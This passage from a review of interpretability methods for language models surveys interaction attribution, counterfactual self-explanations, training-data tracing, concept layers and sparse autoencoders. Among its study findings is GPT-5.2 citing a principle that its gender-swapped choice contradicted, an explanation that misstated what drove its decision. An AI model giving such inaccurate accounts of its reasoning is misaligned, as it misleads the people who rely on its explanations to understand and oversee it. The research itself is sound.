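SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it also uses the fact that when a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. Boosted trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the model's output on masked texts and reads the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to reproduce what the trees had learned.

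*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, a successor to ProxySPEX that had lower errors across 54 datasets. ProxySHAP computes exact interaction scores for the trees and can then add an estimate of what the trees missed. This correction is mainly useful with fewer than 30 features. For larger inputs, it requires far more than nᵏ⁻¹ runs, where n is the number of features and k is the size of the largest interaction. A text of 500 words would need far more than 500 runs for pairs and far more than 250,000 for groups of three.

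The evidence that interactions are sparse is encouraging but partly circular. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports that they are highly sparse in practice. But Butler and colleagues measured the nesting of interactions using coefficients that SPEX had found by assuming sparsity. They also used only 20 samples from each of two tasks, and small models that classify reviews or match images to captions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when interactions are not sparse. A user can check whether it has failed on a particular text by testing how well the coefficients predict the model's output for new masks.

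A more direct test is to change the words that an explanation identifies. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track and there was no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", but Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found an interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". When the researchers replaced all four words with synonyms, the errors almost disappeared. The comparison would have been fairer to SHAP if they had also tried replacing other sets of four words.

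Gradient methods take less compute but require access to the model's weights. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to score how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. Two of its methods did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. They still give each token a single score, so they cannot show that "but" matters because of "bad".

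### One attribute across many prompts

A partial dependence curve sets one feature to the same value for everyone. Doing this to the seventh token of every prompt would be meaningless, because the seventh token plays a different role in each text. The analyst has to choose an attribute instead, such as a person's age, and write it into many prompts:

PD(v) = average of F(attribute v, other details xᵢ, wording w) over all i and w

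The average has to include different wordings because a model may answer the same question differently when somebody rephrases it.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, collected data that could be used to plot such a curve, although they had another purpose. They asked language models whether an American of a given age and education earned more than $50,000, for all 1,920 combinations. Averaging the answers over education at each age would give the partial dependence on age, and the answers for one education level would give an individual curve. They also asked Llama 3.3 70B the question in 50 different wordings. Its answers varied only in a narrow region around the decision boundary, so the wording would hardly affect the curve for this task.

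Free text is harder to vary, because changing one detail can contradict another. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier method for editing single attributes produced medically inconsistent breast cancer patient records, and instead compared real records that differed in at most two features. This avoids impossible cases, much as accumulated local effects do by making only small changes. But if two features differ, the comparison can't show which of them changed the answer.

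### Counterfactuals that a model writes for itself

An applicant could simply ask a language model what would have changed its decision. To test such answers, Mayne and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to alter a case so that their own prediction would change, then gave each altered case back to the same model in a new conversation. Because they already had the model's answer for every combination of features, they could also find the smallest change that would have worked. They measured the overshoot as

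excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

where x is the original case, x′ is the model's suggestion and x* is the closest case with a different prediction.

When the researchers asked OpenAI's o3 for any counterfactual, its edits always changed its prediction, but they usually altered the input far more than necessary. When they asked for the smallest possible change, its edits changed the prediction only about 40% of the time.

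| Task | Any change: average overshoot | Any change: exactly minimal | Smallest change: average overshoot | Smallest change: exactly minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16% | 4.3% | 2% | 26.2% |
| House prices | 42% | 0% | 1% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 50% | 0% | 2% | 17.5% |

The overshoot is a percentage of the largest possible distance in the dataset and includes only successful changes. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it made the task trivial in 46% of cases by choosing the largest house allowed, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The equivalent advice for applicant A would be to get a long history and also clear the missed payment, which works but includes an unnecessary step. Clearing only the missed payment would be a small change that fails.

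Random variation in the models' answers doesn't explain the failures. For Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, 91.4% of the unsuccessful changes failed under all 50 wordings of the question.

Larger models seem better at editing a text to change their own predictions. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters on film reviews and pairs of sentences. With each doubling in size, the share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence. However, the study measured how close each edit was to the original text, not to the smallest edit that would have worked, because nobody can list every possible text. Its results are therefore compatible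 with the overshoot that Mayne and colleagues found. The seven models in that earlier study showed no clear link between general ability and success, though newer models may do better.

A prompt can make a counterfactual look better without making it more accurate. When Kalyvas and colleagues told models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and closer to human judgements, but they changed the answer less often.

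One remedy is to test each edit before showing it. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model revise its edits repeatedly, using feedback such as the explained model's confidence and the words with the highest attributions. It balanced successful changes with small ones better than three earlier methods. This resembles the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed, except that a language model suggests the next input to try.

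### Explanations in the model's own words

Models can also explain their answers in ordinary prose. Mayne and colleagues (2026) measured whether such explanations help somebody predict what the model will do in a similar case:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are 80% accurate without the explanation and 85% accurate with it, the gain is 25% of the possible improvement. The test covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases, and five other language models made the predictions. The gain was between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement, so the explanations were informative but left most of the errors uncorrected.

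About 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle did not settle the decision.

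Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers were less helpful, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers genuine introspection unlikely and notes that asking for an explanation may influence the decision itself. This could have happened in the study by Mayne and colleagues, where the explanation sometimes came before the answer. Either way, the explanations were useful for prediction. A model may be able to report roughly which facts affect its answer but not where its threshold lies, which would reconcile this result with the poor counterfactuals.

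### Tracing outputs to training data

Prototypes explain a prediction by pointing to similar cases. For language models, the usual equivalent is to trace an output to documents in the training data, but "trace" can mean several things.

The simplest method looks for identical wording. *OLMoTrace* (2025) matches passages in a model's output with its full training data of trillions of tokens and displays the matching documents in real time. A match shows that the model could have learned the passage from that document, but not that the document affected the output. The method works only if the developer has access to all the training data.

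Influence functions estimate what difference a training case made, but they need a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the model. With eight billion weights, the matrix would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes a cheaper score called TracIn, which compares gradients directly:

influence of z on t = Σₖ ηₖ × ∇ℓ(z; θₖ) · ∇ℓ(t; θₖ)

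Here z is a training example, t is the output to explain, ℓ is the model's error, θₖ are the weights at a saved point during training and ηₖ is the learning rate at that point. The score is high if learning from z would also have made t more likely. Storing the gradients still takes a lot of space. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) builds on LoRIF, which compresses each document's gradient to 64 numbers per layer and has worked with models of up to 70 billion parameters.

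Removing a document may not change the output, even when the gradients are similar. *Small edits, large models* (2026) therefore uses two methods on the same 72 documents. TrackStar ranks documents by the similarity of their gradients, while MAGIC works backwards through the whole training process to estimate how the error would change without each document. MAGIC comes closer to measuring a document's causal effect, but its scores depend partly on the random order of the documents during training. It was also applied to only 72 documents, whereas OLMoTrace covers trillions of tokens.

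Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing one document can mislead if the data contain near-copies of it, because the model would still learn the same thing from them. In the same way, income and history each got an importance of zero when they supplied identical information. Butler and colleagues (2026) looked for such interactions among training images and found groups of near-duplicates that reinforced each other, as well as dissimilar images that were informative only in combination.

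*DebugLM* (2026) trains a language model to name the dataset behind a response when a user switches on a debugging mode. This takes much less compute than tracing single documents, and a developer can use the answer to filter a bad dataset. But the name is a prediction, so somebody needs to check it.

Unlike MMD-critic, none of these methods looks for a typical case. They carry over the idea of similar or influential examples better than the idea of a prototype.

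### Concept layers

Some developers build named concepts into language models, as concept bottlenecks do for images. Steerling-8B has a layer of this kind just before its output. Madsen and colleagues first had to create a vocabulary, because no existing list of concepts was large enough. They extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a model to label over a trillion tokens of text. The score for each possible next token is then an exact sum:

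score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

A user can see how much each named concept contributed, and can strengthen or suppress it to change the text.

The concept layer makes up 4% of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the layer's effect on performance. Madsen and colleagues provide better evidence by training models with and without the layer at many sizes. They found that the layer reduced performance slightly, and that this reduction did not grow over a thousandfold increase in computing power.

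The unnamed part, like the 500 extra values in Espinosa Zarlenga's bird model, keeps information that a strict bottleneck may discard. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes this risk. The sum is exact, but that doesn't guarantee that the concepts match their labels, most of which were generated by a machine.

Other designs use concepts that have no names. In *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), the model learns its own concept dimensions at several layers. Some of the earlier systems the paper describes choose concepts using an ontology, an organised list of the terms in a field. Only these ontology-based systems are knowledge infusion in the original sense, because they put an expert's vocabulary into the model.

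### Sparse autoencoder features

Most language models have no concept layer, so researchers look for concepts in finished ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction, called a feature, and nearly all of the strengths a are zero for any given text. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is strongest and give it a name.

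With concept activation vectors, the analyst names a concept and then looks for its direction. An autoencoder reverses this order, so the meaning of a feature is a hypothesis based on examples, much like a person's guess about what a ProtoPNet prototype represents. Madsen and colleagues add that a feature can help reconstruct the activations without being a causal unit in the model's computation.

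The features also depend on how the analyst prepares the activations. Autoencoders usually process one token at a time. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) instead averages the activations over a whole passage before training. In examples using documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times as long as the average training passage, the averaged version identified high-level themes more reliably than the usual one, though this evidence is only suggestive. But if two autoencoders give different lists of concepts for the same model and text, neither list can simply be *the* concepts that the model uses.

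A feature is more plausibly a concept in the earlier sense if people can use its name to predict which new texts activate it, and if changing its strength changes the output in the way the name suggests. A concept layer makes the second condition easy to test because the output is a direct sum of the concepts' contributions. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues more generally that developers should design concepts into language models instead of only recovering them after training.

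### New units or a new kind of explanation

Butler and colleagues (2026) make the case that the concepts carry over to large language models. They use the same method for words in a prompt, examples in the training data and attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. They remove some of these units, measure the change and look for interactions. When they applied the method to a Llama model answering history questions, attention heads in early layers contributed mostly independently. Interactions mattered more in later layers, mainly between heads in the same layer. Removing heads based on these results could improve performance on the task.

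The opposing view is that explaining a language model requires an account of its internal mechanism. Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary training does not guarantee that an explanation computed afterwards corresponds to anything the model uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise calls for a causal model of a system's parts. The scores for attention heads do not provide such a model, because they show which heads matter together but not what those heads compute.

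The experiments support the view that the concepts carry over for questions about what a model responds to. The researchers found the four words behind the trolley error and exposed GPT-5.2's inconsistent principle without looking inside either model. Self-explanations performed better than explanations from stronger models, which is weaker evidence for the other view. This suggests that one answer does not reveal everything about how a model decides, but an outsider could learn more by testing the model on further cases.

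Understanding the mechanism matters more when researchers want to know why a model responds as it does, or how it will behave on texts unlike any they have tried. Kang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini had learned the original trolley problem too well. The synonym test fits this explanation but cannot confirm it, because the model might instead have misread "away" whenever those four words appeared together. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could look for the part of the network that recalls the original puzzle, switch it off and see whether the model then answers the altered version correctly.
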